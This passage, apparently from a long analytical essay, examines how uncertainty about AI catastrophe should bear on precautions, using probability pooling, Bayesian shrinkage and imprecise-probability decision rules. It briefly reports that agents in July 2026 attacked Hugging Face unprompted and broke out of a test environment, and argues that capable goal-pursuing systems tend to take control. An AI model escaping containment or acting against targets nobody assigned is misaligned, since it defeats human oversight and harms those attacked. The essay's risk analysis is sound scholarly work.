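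| The same, with catastrophe split into an engineered pandemic, an automated war and a gradual loss of control | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| The first list, with "richer" split into 98 versions by which industry gains most | 100 | 1 | 1% |

The world is the same in every row. In the last row, p equals the action threshold, so adding one more pleasant future to the list would lead us to reject the precaution.

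Cowen is right that every specific scenario is unlikely, but so is almost anything described in enough detail. Everyone dies, even though any particular combination of date and cause is very unlikely for a given person. If there were a thousand detailed futures, each with a probability of 0.1%, and fifty were catastrophic, the chance of catastrophe would be 5%.

Pessimists can make the same mistake in reverse. Some argue that very few possible arrangements of matter, or possible goals for a mind, would leave humans alive and well, so anyone who is truly agnostic should expect the worst. But developers train AI systems on human writing and human feedback rather than picking their goals at random. This training may fail, but we can't learn how often by counting possible goals.

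A better argument for pessimism doesn't depend on counting. If people build systems that are more capable than humans, work faster, copy themselves and pursue goals, those systems will tend to end up in control, whichever route events take. Anyone who accepts this can doubt every detailed story about how AI takes over and still think the total risk is high, just as a chess novice can expect to lose to a grandmaster without predicting the moves. The claim may be false, since such systems might remain under human direction. But rejecting it requires an argument about how they would behave, and the unpredictability of history doesn't provide one.

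### Zero until proven

The last reading is that a danger has a probability of zero until someone proves it exists. Alexander compares this to the first weeks of COVID-19, when, as he tells it, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between people. Nobody had studied the question, so there was no evidence that it couldn't spread either, but the doctors treated the absence of studies as a finding.

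It is often reasonable to doubt a claim that has no evidence in its favour. If nobody has shown that a drug cures cancer, it probably doesn't, because most substances don't. But this inference also relies on a base rate, and it yields a low probability rather than zero. The difference matters because the usual rule for learning from evidence multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so someone who started at zero would have to stay there whatever AI systems did.

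The rule also can't apply to every possible future at once. If nobody can predict the effects of AI, then nobody can prove that it will bring prosperity or that it will change little, so the rule would give those futures a probability of zero too. But one of the possible futures has to happen, so their probabilities have to add up to 1. The rule is usable only if someone chooses which outcome counts as the default.

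### Does total uncertainty mean 50%?

Alexander replies with his own rule that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic" (both terms are made up), should give it a probability of 50%. Anyone with another estimate must be relying on something besides uncertainty.

This rule has the same fault as counting scenarios. Exactly one of these three statements must be true: AI will cause human extinction, AI will cause a permanent loss of control without extinction, or AI will do neither. But a totally uncertain person who followed the rule would give each of them 50%, for a total of 150%.

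A participant in *Culture War Roundup for the week of January 15, 2024* (2024), a discussion thread on the forum The Motte, pointed out a related problem. Suppose someone claims to know nothing about bloxors, and so gives each of 100 bloxors an independent 50% chance of being greeblic. That person must be almost certain that fewer than 70 are greeblic, because the chance of at least 70 is about 0.004%.

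Another participant suggested treating the share of greeblic bloxors as unknown. If every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, a single bloxor still has a 50% chance of being greeblic, and the chance that at least 70 are rises to about 31%. But the chance that all 100 are greeblic is only about 1%, and this person is totally uncertain about the statement "all bloxors are greeblic" too. According to the thread, Alexander has answered that the rule covers only elementary statements, not compound ones. That would help if people could tell which statements are elementary, but someone who doesn't know what the words mean can't.

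Alexander doesn't need the number, though. He never derived his 33% or his 20% from it, and he later wrote that people who reject 50% for AI do so because they know quite a lot. He can still make the weaker point that total ignorance doesn't favour any particular probability, so it doesn't favour a low one.

### Long arguments and the burden of proof

Some arguments similar to Cowen's are stronger, and he may have had some of them in mind. He mocks arguments for doom that have nine parts and depend on terms invented on LessWrong a decade earlier, and long arguments are indeed fragile. If each of nine steps has an 80% chance of being right, given that the steps before it are right, the chance that all nine are right is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. That is still well above the 1% threshold. The chance would fall below 1% only if the steps averaged less than about 60% each.

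Even when such an argument fails, its conclusion may be true for another reason. If one of the nine steps is wrong, we are left with whatever we would have believed without the argument. A commenter on *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), a post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, made this point about uncertain models in general, saying that doubt about a pessimistic model is reassuring only if one has reasons for optimism that don't depend on that model.

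Ben Garfinkel, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, gives Cowen some support by observing that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. Garfinkel thinks it can be reasonable to give a newly suggested danger a credence of around 10% before anyone has looked at it closely. If closer study always settled the matter, about nine in ten such dangers would turn out to be harmless, and the dangers still feared would mostly be those that nobody had managed to study. This could explain why AI looks both dangerous and obscure, even if it is harmless. But it doesn't make 10% too high, since one in ten of the suggested dangers would be real.

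Cowen also makes a more political argument, about the burden of proof. In an interview he introduced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he said that the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to give up freedom and empower the state over an uncertain danger. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar view of government policy. This position is reasonable, but it is about what a government may do, not how large the risk is. A jury should acquit a defendant it thinks is 80% likely to be guilty, even though that defendant is probably guilty.

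In the worked example, a person who cares a great deal about freedom could count its loss among the harms of a precaution. That would raise the action threshold without changing p, but only for precautions that restrict people. It wouldn't be a reason to neglect voluntary safety research, which Cowen supports.

His reply about the plane is also about what to do. Even if uncertainty is coming whatever we do, we can still choose between planes, and people who expect to fly eventually have good reason to work on the landing gear. His point about China could be correct even if the risk were large. If the chance of disaster were 20% with American companies leading and 30% with Chinese companies leading, the United States might be right to go ahead, but it would still be accepting a 20% chance of disaster.

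Another commenter on Ngo's post read Cowen as saying that our civilisation has done well by letting people act on their own judgment when they didn't know what would happen, and should keep doing what has worked. This may be the most charitable interpretation, because it relies on a long record rather than ignorance. But that record comes almost entirely from mistakes that people survived and could correct, and the dispute is about a mistake that they might not survive or be able to correct.

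### Two ways of stating a credence

Ngo thinks some of this disagreement comes from differences in how people state probabilities. Some follow what he calls inside view norms and report the probability their own model implies. Others follow Knightian norms and first adjust that probability for gaps in the model that they can't identify. For example, someone might be unable to imagine any plausible future in which humans cooperate with aliens. Asked how likely such cooperation is, they would say near zero under inside view norms, but might say 10% or 30% under Knightian norms.

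When someone with inside view norms says that the risk from AI is 90%, a listener with Knightian norms hears a claim to know the future better than anyone could. The two then argue about forecasting and never get to AI. Ngo had this experience in a debate with the pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and he recommends saying something like "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive" instead. The listener can then ask about those paths, whether or not they would express that view as 90%.

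Ngo's alien example also shows that Knightian norms can raise a probability, because they move both very high and very low estimates towards the middle. Someone who applies them to Yudkowsky's confidence in doom should also apply them to the sceptics' 0.12%, which would probably go up.

Ngo suggests that the clearest way to report such a credence is in three parts: the probability that a statement is true, the probability that it is false, and a remainder for everything the speaker can't model. In practice people add the remainder to one of the two probabilities, usually counting it against whoever they think has the burden of proof. He calls this unprincipled, and it may explain how "nobody can predict this" comes to sound like "this is unlikely". Suppose someone uses their models to assign 0.5% to catastrophe and 29.5% to safety, and leaves the other 70% unassigned. The reported risk is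 70.5% if the burden is on those who predict safety, but only 0.5% if it is on those who predict catastrophe, which is too low to justify the precaution in the worked example.

### The missing premise

To get from "nobody can predict this" to "the risk is small", one has to know how much of the unassigned 70% is catastrophic. If that share is q, then:

p = 0.5% + 70% × q

For p to stay below 1%, q has to be less than about 0.7%. The missing premise is therefore that catastrophes make up too small a share of the futures nobody can foresee to bring the total to the action threshold. The inference is valid if we add this premise. Otherwise, p could be above or below the threshold, even if everyone agrees that nobody can predict what will happen.

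The premise could be true. Its best support is the record of earlier technologies and the ability of societies to notice and correct harm, but this supports the premise only to the extent that AI resembles those technologies. A printing press does nothing until someone operates it, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 chose a target that nobody had given them. Someone who still believes that AI is similar enough, and that q is below 0.7%, is forecasting the long-run effects of AI, which Cowen says nobody can do.

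## What follows if the uncertainty is folded into one probability?

Someone who can't say how large q is may still think some values more likely than others. Similarly, a person torn between the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% can estimate how likely each group is to be right. That estimate is a second-order probability, a probability about another probability. Anyone who maximises expected value can use second-order probabilities to turn a range into one number, which is usually enough to make the decision.

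### Why only the mean matters

Suppose a person thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right. The precaution in the worked example has a net gain of 100p − 1, so it loses 0.88 units if the sceptics are right and gains 19 if the concerned group is. The expected gain is:

0.5 × (−0.88) + 0.5 × 19 = 9.06

Averaging the probabilities first gives the same answer. The mean of 0.12% and 20% is 10.06%, and 100 × 10.06% − 1 is 9.06. The two methods agree because the gain rises in a straight line with p, so they would agree for any values and weights. The spread around the mean makes no difference, so someone certain that p is 10.06% should make the same choice as someone torn equally between 0.12% and 20%.

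Gambling works the same way, though this may seem to give doubt too little influence. Suppose two urns each hold 10,000 balls, with 12 red balls in one and 2,000 in the other. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and then draws a ball. Over many games, about 10.06% of the draws will be red, and anyone who sells bets on red for less than 10.06% of the payout will lose money, however unsure they are about the urn in any particular game.

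The two groups don't have to get equal weight. If w is the weight on the concerned group's figure, the mean reaches the 1% action threshold when:

20% × w + 0.12% × (1 − w) = 1%

This gives w = 4.4%. Someone who gives 95% weight to the sceptics' figure and 5% to the concerned group's should therefore still take the precaution. To neglect the risk, they would have to be more than 95.6% sure that the sceptics are right, which is a lot of confidence given that eight weeks of argument barely narrowed the dispute.

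The shortcut fails if the precaution works less well when the danger is greater. Suppose it removes a tenth of the risk if p is 0.12% but only a hundredth if p is 20%, because the AI systems that make p high can get around simple safeguards. It prevents an expected loss of 0.12 units in the first case and 2 units in the second. If the two cases get equal weight, the average is 1.06 units, so the precaution barely covers its cost.

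The spread also matters if people can learn more before they act. With equal weights, finding out which group is right would be worth 0.44 units, because half the time it would save the 0.88 units that the precaution wastes when the sceptics are right. If the precaution cost 15 units instead of 1, it wouldn't be worth taking at 10.06%. But it would gain 5 units if p turned out to be 20%, so a study that settled the question would be worth 2.5 units. A wide spread can justify paying for research if it can produce an answer before the danger arrives.

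### Bates's model

Most arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe have several steps, and people are unsure about each one. Bates, who has a background in health economics, examined how this uncertainty affects the overall probability of catastrophe in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts. Bates asked them to assume that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can match humans at a wide range of tasks, and broke the argument into six steps adapted from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith.

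| Step, assuming the earlier ones happen | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% |
| AGI that shares human goals is much harder to build than AGI that only looks attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately sets the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI encounters situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% |
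| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

Bates included the third step because he was interested only in AI that escapes human control, not in people who misuse it. Multiplying the six averages gives 18.7%. When Bates asked for the overall probability directly, the average answer was 23.2%.

Bates then had a computer choose one respondent's answer to each step at random, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. Bates summarised the results with their geometric mean, 1.6%.

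Many of the results are low because one low answer lowers a product more than one high answer raises it. If every step has a probability of 60%, the product is 4.7%. Changing one step to 10% divides the product by six, while changing it to 100% less than doubles it. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is under 3%, and that people who worry about AI systematically overestimate it.

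The low results don't reduce the mean, though. When a computer draws the answers independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, apart from sampling noise, so the mean should still be close to 18.7%. Bates puts the simple average at perhaps around 15%. The drop to 1.6% comes from using a geometric mean instead of an arithmetic one.

Bates acknowledges that the independent draws are a weakness. Someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the others. Suppose there are two steps, and half of the respondents give 90% to both while the other half give 10% to both. Multiplying the average answers gives 25%, but averaging the respondents' own totals gives 41%. Mixing answers from different people can also produce combinations that none of them believes.

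Bates did not present 1.6% as a reason to ignore the risk. Bates wrote that a donor who was told that giving bone marrow to a stranger carried a 1.6% chance of death would have to think very hard about it. The precaution in the worked example would gain 0.6 units at that probability.

### Which average?

The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. For 0.12% and 20%, it is 1.55%. The flaw in applying it directly to probabilities is that the results don't add up to 100%. The same two groups give "no catastrophe" probabilities of 99.88% and 80%, which have a geometric mean of 89.4%. Added to the 1.55% for catastrophe, that makes only 90.9%, although one of the two outcomes must happen.

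Bates used the geometric mean of the odds, which avoids this problem. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.25, and 0.12% gives odds of about 0.0012. Their geometric mean is about 0.0173, which converts back to a probability of 1.70%. Pooling the chances of no catastrophe in the same way gives 98.30%, so the two results add up to 100%.

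One advantage of this method is that if new evidence doubles everyone's odds, it doubles the pooled odds too, so it doesn't matter whether forecasters update before or after pooling. The method is also sensitive to how low a low estimate is. If the sceptics had said one in a million instead of 0.12%, the geometric mean would have fallen sharply, while the arithmetic mean would have stayed at about 10%. But a geometric mean can give a single confident person too much influence. If nine forecasters say 20% and one says zero, the pooled figure is zero.

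How an expected-value maximiser should combine the two figures depends on what they represent. If they are rival hypotheses about the chance of a catastrophe, like the two urns, the arithmetic mean is correct. Someone who sold bets on a red ball for 1.70 units each, and paid out 100 units whenever a red ball was drawn, would lose an average of 8.36 units per game. But the two groups' estimates may be more like noisy readings of the same evidence. In that case the truth could easily lie between them, and an average near 2% is a reasonable guess at where.

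Someone who accepts that guess will still be unsure how far p is from the middle. One way to represent this is a log-uniform distribution, which spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude, so that p is as likely to be between 0.2% and 2% as between 2% and 20%. Over the range from a to b, the mean of this distribution is:

(b − a) / ln(b/a) = (20% − 0.12%) / ln(167) = 3.9%

The median of p is 1.55%, the same as the geometric mean of the two ends. The mean is higher, at 3.9%, because p can be more than 18 percentage points above the median but less than 1.5 points below it. A person with these beliefs should act as though p were 3.9%, even though they think it is as likely to be under 1.55% as over it.

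| How the two figures are combined | Result | Net gain from the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 10.06% | 9.06 |
| Mean of a log-uniform spread | 3.9% | 2.9 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.70% | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 1.55% | 0.55 |

All of these favour the precaution when the two groups are weighted equally, but the dispute matters for someone who trusts the sceptics more. A weighted geometric mean of odds reaches the threshold only if the concerned group's figure has a weight of at least about 40%, compared with 4.4% for the arithmetic mean. Someone who gives that group a weight of 30% will therefore take the precaution under the arithmetic mean and refuse it under the geometric mean. An argument for neglecting the risk can thus depend mostly on the choice of average, and the geometric mean is hard to defend as a guide to betting when the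 weights are the chances that each group is right.

### Shrinking the estimate

A better argument for a low probability is that the alarming estimates are noisy, and we should adjust a noisy estimate towards what we expected before we saw it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this argument about charities in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011).

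Karnofsky's example is a website that ranks beers. It counts each beer as though it had ten extra reviews with the site's average score of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with one five-star review gets a score of 3.78, while a beer with a hundred of them gets 4.88. A single review is some evidence about a beer, but it could easily be a fluke, so the beer's score depends mostly on the site's average.

Statisticians call the starting belief a prior. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a bell curve, the adjusted estimate is an average of the prior's mean and the original estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation). The less reliable the estimate, the closer the result stays to the prior. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the implications of this model for GiveWell.

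AI estimates vary by factors of ten, so it makes sense to apply the rule to their base-10 logarithms, where 10% is −1 and 0.01% is −4. Suppose someone's prior is centred on 0.01% with a standard deviation of 1, so they are about two-thirds sure that p lies within a factor of ten of 0.01%. They then hear an estimate of 10%, and think its error also has a standard deviation of 1. The two get equal weight:

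(−4 − 1) / 2 = −2.5

This converts to a median of 0.32%, well below the action threshold. But the new standard deviation is still about 0.71, so the distribution has a long upper tail that raises its mean to about 1.2%, above the threshold. The person should therefore take the precaution, even though they think there is about a 76% chance that p is below 1%.

That margin is small, and other numbers that seem reasonable reverse the decision. In the next table, the standard deviations are in factors of ten, and the means leave out the small part of each curve that lies above 100%.

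| Centre of prior | SD of prior | SD of estimate's error | New median | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 | 1% | 3.3% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1 | 0.32% | 1.2% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.37% |
| 0.01% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 2 | 0.04% | 0.32% |

With both standard deviations at 1, the mean falls below 1% once the prior is centred below about 0.007%. A more confident prior or a much noisier estimate also leads to neglect. So this argument can succeed without making the mistake of treating unpredictable dangers as small, but someone has to defend the prior it relies on.

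The record of past inventions isn't enough to defend a prior as low as 0.01%. Laplace's rule gives about 1% after a hundred inventions that didn't cause extinction, and it would take about 10,000 to reach 0.01%. Humanity's long survival is also limited support, because that record mostly concerns natural dangers. Karnofsky saw the same difficulty in choosing a prior for charities, since nobody knows whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, health charities or charities in general. He still thought that leaving out the prior was a bigger mistake than choosing it by judgment.

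A forecaster who says 10% has usually already considered that most technologies don't kill everyone. If their estimate reflects that, shrinking it toward the same prior counts the prior twice. But we tend to hear about the most alarming estimates, and a figure that someone picked because it was the highest of many probably needs more shrinking than one picked at random.

### Pascal's mugging and tiny probabilities

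Karnofsky also used his adjustment to answer a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people unless you hand over five dollars. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the stranger can always name enough victims to make the expected harm outweigh the loss of five dollars. Almost everyone thinks paying would be absurd, so many people suspect that something is wrong with following expected value when the stakes are huge.

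In GiveWell's version, ordinary actions have an average value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the mugger claims that paying has a value of X. If the error in that claim has a standard deviation of X too, the adjusted value is:

X / (X² + 1)

At X = 10 this is about 0.1, and at X = 100 it is about 0.01, so a bigger threat deserves less attention. But this result depends on the bell curve, which makes actions of extraordinary value almost impossible from the start. In the earlier calculation with logarithms, the curve had a longer tail, and the mean stayed above the threshold even though the median was low.

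Another response to the mugger is to round very small probabilities down to zero. The result then depends on how we divide up the dangers, as it did when we counted scenarios. If the cutoff is one in 10,000, we count a danger with a probability of one in 1,000, but we ignore the same danger if we split it into a hundred separate scenarios of one in 100,000 each.

AI risk may not need either solution. The journalist Dylan Matthews had objected that nobody could tell whether a charity reduced the odds of doom by a tiny fraction or by one many orders of magnitude smaller. In Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), Scott Alexander agreed that an argument depending on such numbers would be very shaky, but said that people who worry about AI generally don't rely on that argument.

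The philosopher Huw Price gives a similar reply in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He accepts that Pascal's mugging is a reasonable worry about this principle, but says it isn't relevant to AI because the "claimed probabilities of disaster are very far from tiny".

Price compares AI to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about launching in the cold. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000, while the engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated about one in 100. As with AI, nobody had run large statistical trials, and Price concludes that people often have to work with rough expert judgments because doing nothing is also a choice. But the engineers had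 detailed knowledge of the part that failed, whereas nobody has yet built the AI systems that people fear most.

The word "claimed" matters in Price's reply, because a mugger could also claim a 10% chance of disaster. AI differs from the mugging because many people who know the subject make the claim and can give reasons for it. Price recognises this when he says that any practical answer to the mugger has to rely on the expertise of those raising the concern.

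The probability to compare with the mugger's is the chance that the precaution prevents the disaster, which is smaller than p. In the worked example it is a tenth of p, or about one in 650 at the lowest of the four averages. Governments and families routinely pay to prevent disasters less likely than that. A single donor's chance of preventing the disaster would be much smaller, but so would the donor's share of the cost. Most people would still consider a flood barrier worthwhile if a million taxpayers split the cost.

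Price also suggests a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI, based on commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per ten million flights. The comparison shows how far current estimates of AI risk are from ordinary safety standards, but it doesn't establish how much a government should spend. The probability of disaster that justifies a precaution depends on what the precaution costs and how well it works, so a terrible outcome lowers that threshold much further for a cheap safety test than for a worldwide ban.

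### Can any speculative danger command resources?

If a 5% weight on an alarming estimate is enough to justify a precaution, people could demand precautions against almost anything. Suppose a cosmologist can't rule out that we live in a computer simulation that someone will switch off this century. Out of modesty, she gives a 5% weight to a theory that puts the chance of this at 20%. The mean is then at least 1%, which meets the threshold for AI. Averaging seems to encourage people to invent theories that nobody can refute, and to put well-studied dangers at a disadvantage because their estimates are low and reliable.

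The objection is right that taking a mean doesn't correct careless weights, and someone who gives 5% to every idea they can't refute will have a long list of probable disasters. But the weights have to be consistent with one another. If someone gives each of thirty disasters a 5% chance of being the first to end civilisation, the total is 150%, so some of the weights must be too high.

In the cosmologist's case, there is also no known precaution that would remove a tenth of the risk of a shutdown, and an action that might prevent a shutdown seems just as likely to provoke one. In the AI case, experts give reasons, and there are systems to study and safeguards to test, all of which are open to criticism. This makes a 5% weight on the concerned group's estimate easier to defend than a 5% weight on the simulation theory.

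Some people object to using a single probability even when the weights behind it are chosen carefully. Someone might assign 50% both to heads on a well-tested coin and to a claim they barely understand. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that treating these cases alike is unsatisfactory, because people should be more hesitant to act when they are less sure of the reasoning. An expected-value maximiser also has some reason to hesitate over the claim, since further study could easily change that 50% and might be worth waiting for, whereas studying the coin would be pointless. But if no further information is coming, the expected-value maximiser has to treat bets on the two the same way.

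### A minimal argument and a low prior

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) tries to make the case for precaution with as few assumptions as possible. He starts from the premise that humanity will eventually build artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because nothing in principle prevents it. Given reasonable uncertainty, he says, we should allow at least a 1% chance of this happening within five years. He adds that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long, and that even slower progress could gradually take power away from people. He concludes that AI risk calls for urgent research and precautions, since we shouldn't neglect a credible near-term danger of this size.

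The 1% here is the chance of building the technology, so the chance of a catastrophe is lower. If superintelligence had a 20% chance of causing one, the five-year risk would be 0.2%, below the worked example's threshold. Chappell's argument therefore works only if the loss is larger or the precaution less burdensome than in the example. In his earlier essay, *X-Risk Agnosticism*, he suggests that society should invest something in reducing catastrophic risks unless it can rule them out to a probability of perhaps one in a million. For a precaution that removes a tenth of the risk, this threshold is right if a catastrophe would be ten million times as bad as taking the precaution. That may be true of a modest research budget when the loss is human extinction, but probably not of stopping AI development.

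The main reply was a comment by the forum user fergusq under Chappell's essay. Fergusq's prior for superintelligence arriving in any given decade is far below 1%, because most decades won't be the one in which it arrives. Fergusq sees almost no evidence to raise that prior, because current language models can't work out which abilities they lack and then learn them efficiently. If the field is heading in the wrong direction, its fast progress doesn't show that superintelligence is near. Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas about computing machines in 1843, and the first general-purpose digital computer took another century.

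Chappell answered that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade when AI has just surprised almost everyone and some experts think more of the same could produce it than in an arbitrary decade. He added that Lovelace probably should have thought continued rapid progress more likely in her own time than in an arbitrary decade, but that she could still have been about 99% sure that the field would soon hit a hurdle.

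The disagreement has the same structure as the one about the two groups' estimates. Suppose the chance of superintelligence within ten years is 0.1% if current methods are a dead end and 20% if they aren't. Someone who is 90% sure of a dead end should put the total chance at about 2.1%, and would need to be more than 95% sure to get below 1%. Another commenter, David Mathers, asked why anyone should be close to certain about a hard question on which other smart people disagree. Fergusq replied that we should judge the arguments, not the people who make them. But people also make mistakes when they judge arguments, and most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, so it's hard to see what could justify 95% confidence that current methods are a dead end.

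Fergusq's other objection is harder to answer, because it would apply even if the risk were high. They say that nobody can do useful safety research on a technology that doesn't exist yet, and that companies, universities and governments already spend plenty on the problem. The first claim looks too strong after July 2026, when existing agents broke out of a test environment and gave researchers a case of lost control to study. But an extra precaution may well achieve less than the worked example assumes. If it removed a hundredth of the risk instead of a tenth, the action threshold would rise from 1% to 10%. Of the four averages, only the equal-weight mean, at 10.06%, would still exceed it, and only just.

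## What follows if beliefs are a range of probabilities?

Reducing a range to one probability requires weights, such as a 50% chance that the concerned group is right. Some philosophers think the evidence on questions like this is often too thin to support any particular weights, and that a reasonable person should then keep the range.

### A committee in one head

A representor is the set of probability functions that represents an imprecise state of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes it as a committee in one person's head. Each member has an exact credence about everything, and the person believes what all the members agree on. For AI, one member might put p at 0.12%, another at 3% and another at 20%. A person whose committee covers that range believes a catastrophe is less likely than a coin landing heads, because every member does.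 But the person has no view on whether it is more likely than drawing the one marked ball from an urn of fifty, because the members disagree.

This is different from having an exact credence that is hard to find. Someone might have a credence of 3% without being able to tell by introspection, or might think that a correct number exists and a cleverer person could work it out. In either case, they are uncertain about a hidden number, so they could assign probabilities to its possible values and take the mean. People who defend representors think there may be no hidden number. Elga (2010) illustrates this view in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, although he goes on to reject it. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. A bigger brain or a faster computer wouldn't help anyone choose between 18% and 54% as the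 probability that the next object is toothpaste, because the evidence itself doesn't favour either.

A range from 0.12% to 20% doesn't mean that the middle is the best guess or that all the values are equally likely to be correct. Either claim would be about a single correct number hidden in the range.

### Why thin evidence might call for a range

The philosopher James M. Joyce distinguishes the weight of evidence (how much there is) from its balance (which way it points). Someone who uses exact probabilities would probably give heads a 50% chance both for a coin that tests have shown to be fair and for a coin of unknown bias. Joyce would represent the belief about the second coin with a range from 0% to 100%, which shows how little we know about it.

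Many people also bet as though the difference matters. In an example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No single credence fits both preferences for an expected-value maximiser, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely. This pattern is an example of ambiguity aversion, a preference for options with known probabilities over options with unknown ones. It may not tell us much about rationality, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a rival explanation, that people suspect a trick whenever somebody offers them a bet, and some experiments have found the pattern to be rarer than is commonly thought.

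Another argument concerns suspending judgement. If a person with an exact credence gives one side of a bet an expected value of 3, the other side has an expected value of −3 for them, so they must find at least one side of every bet acceptable. That seems wrong for the bag of toothpaste and jellyfish, where declining both sides is sensible.

The philosopher Mark Kaplan distinguishes being undecided from being indifferent. A person who is sure that p is exactly 1% is indifferent about the precaution in the worked example, so any small discount would make them prefer to take it. A person with the full range of probabilities is undecided, and a discount may not give them a preference. If the cost fell from 1 unit to 0.5, the gain would range from −0.38 to 19.5, so they would still be undecided.

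It isn't clear what a neutral best guess would be, which makes the usual advice to act on one hard to follow. An even spread of belief over the values of p has a mean of 10.06%, while the log-uniform spread has a mean of 3.9%. If the precaution cost 5 units, the two would lead to opposite decisions. Climate scientists face the same problem when they model how long ice stays in a cloud. An even spread over that time gives an uneven spread over how fast the ice falls, although the two quantities describe nearly the same thing.

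People who prefer exact credences can reply that we have to act anyway, so we may as well pick a number. But we can act on a number without believing it. Weirich argues in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* that an imprecise probability may stay imprecise however long someone reflects, because reflection can't make up for missing information.

### Rules for choosing with a range

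A person with a range of probabilities also has a range of expected values. Doing nothing has an expected value of −1,000p, which runs from −1.2 at the lowest probability to −200 at the highest. The precaution has an expected value of −900p − 1, which runs from −2.08 to −181. Let R be the representor and Eₚ(f) the expected value of an option f under a probability p in R.

Maximality is the rule that an option is permissible unless some other option has higher expected value on every probability function in the representor. In symbols, f is permissible unless there is an option g such that:

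Eₚ(g) > Eₚ(f) for every p in R

The precaution is 0.88 units worse than doing nothing at the bottom of the range and 19 units better at the top. Neither option is better across the whole range, so maximality permits both.

E-admissibility permits an option only if it is the best one, or ties for best, according to at least one member of the committee:

Eₚ(f) ≥ Eₚ(g) for every option g, for at least one p in R

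Doing nothing is best at 0.12% and the precaution is best at 20%, so E-admissibility also permits both.

The two rules can disagree when there are more than two options. For example, a half-measure might cost 0.6 units and remove a twentieth of the risk, for a gain of 50p − 0.6. It is never the best option, because doing nothing beats it when p is below 1.2% and the full precaution beats it when p is above 0.8%. E-admissibility therefore rules it out, but maximality permits it because neither of the other options beats it at every probability in the range. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, counts this as a weakness of maximality, since no member of the committee would choose the half-measure. He still finds maximality at least as good as its rivals, partly because E-admissibility can't accommodate people who strictly prefer known odds in both of Ellsberg's choices.

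Other rules usually pick a single option. Maximin expected value compares the options by their worst expected values:

choose the f with the highest minimum of Eₚ(f) over R

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) compares this to playing a game against nature, which chooses the probability that hurts the player most. The worst expected values are −181 for the precaution and −200 for doing nothing, so maximin favours the precaution. In this example, following maximin means acting as though p were 20%, and so accepting a loss of up to 20 units to take the precaution. Mogensen objects that such pessimism may be rationally permissible but surely isn't rationally required. Maximax, the optimistic counterpart, compares the best expected values instead. These are −2.08 for the precaution and −1.2 for doing nothing, so maximax favours doing nothing.

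The Hurwicz rule mixes the two. It scores each option by:

α × (lowest Eₚ) + (1 − α) × (highest Eₚ)

The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how pessimistic the person is. The precaution scores higher when 19α is greater than 0.88(1 − α), which happens once α passes about 4.4%. The arithmetic is the same as for a weighted average of the two groups' estimates, which reaches the action threshold when the concerned group's figure gets about 4.4% of the weight. But α describes how someone responds when they have no probability that the concerned group is right, so it is not an estimate of that probability.

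Minimax regret looks at how much an option could fall short of the best choice. The regret of an option at a given p is the gap between its expected value and that of the best option at the same p:

choose the f with the lowest maximum, over R, of [highest Eₚ(g) − Eₚ(f)]

The precaution's greatest regret is 0.88, and the greatest regret from doing nothing is 19, so minimax regret favours the precaution.

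| Rule | Precaution | Doing nothing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | better at 20% | better at 0.12% | either is permissible |
| E-admissibility | best at 20% | best at 0.12% | either is permissible |
| Maximin | −181 | −200 | take the precaution |
| Maximax | −2.08 | −1.2 | do nothing |
| Hurwicz | −181α − 2.08(1 − α) | −200α − 1.2(1 − α) | take the precaution if α is above 4.4% |
| Minimax regret | 0.88 | 19 | take the precaution |

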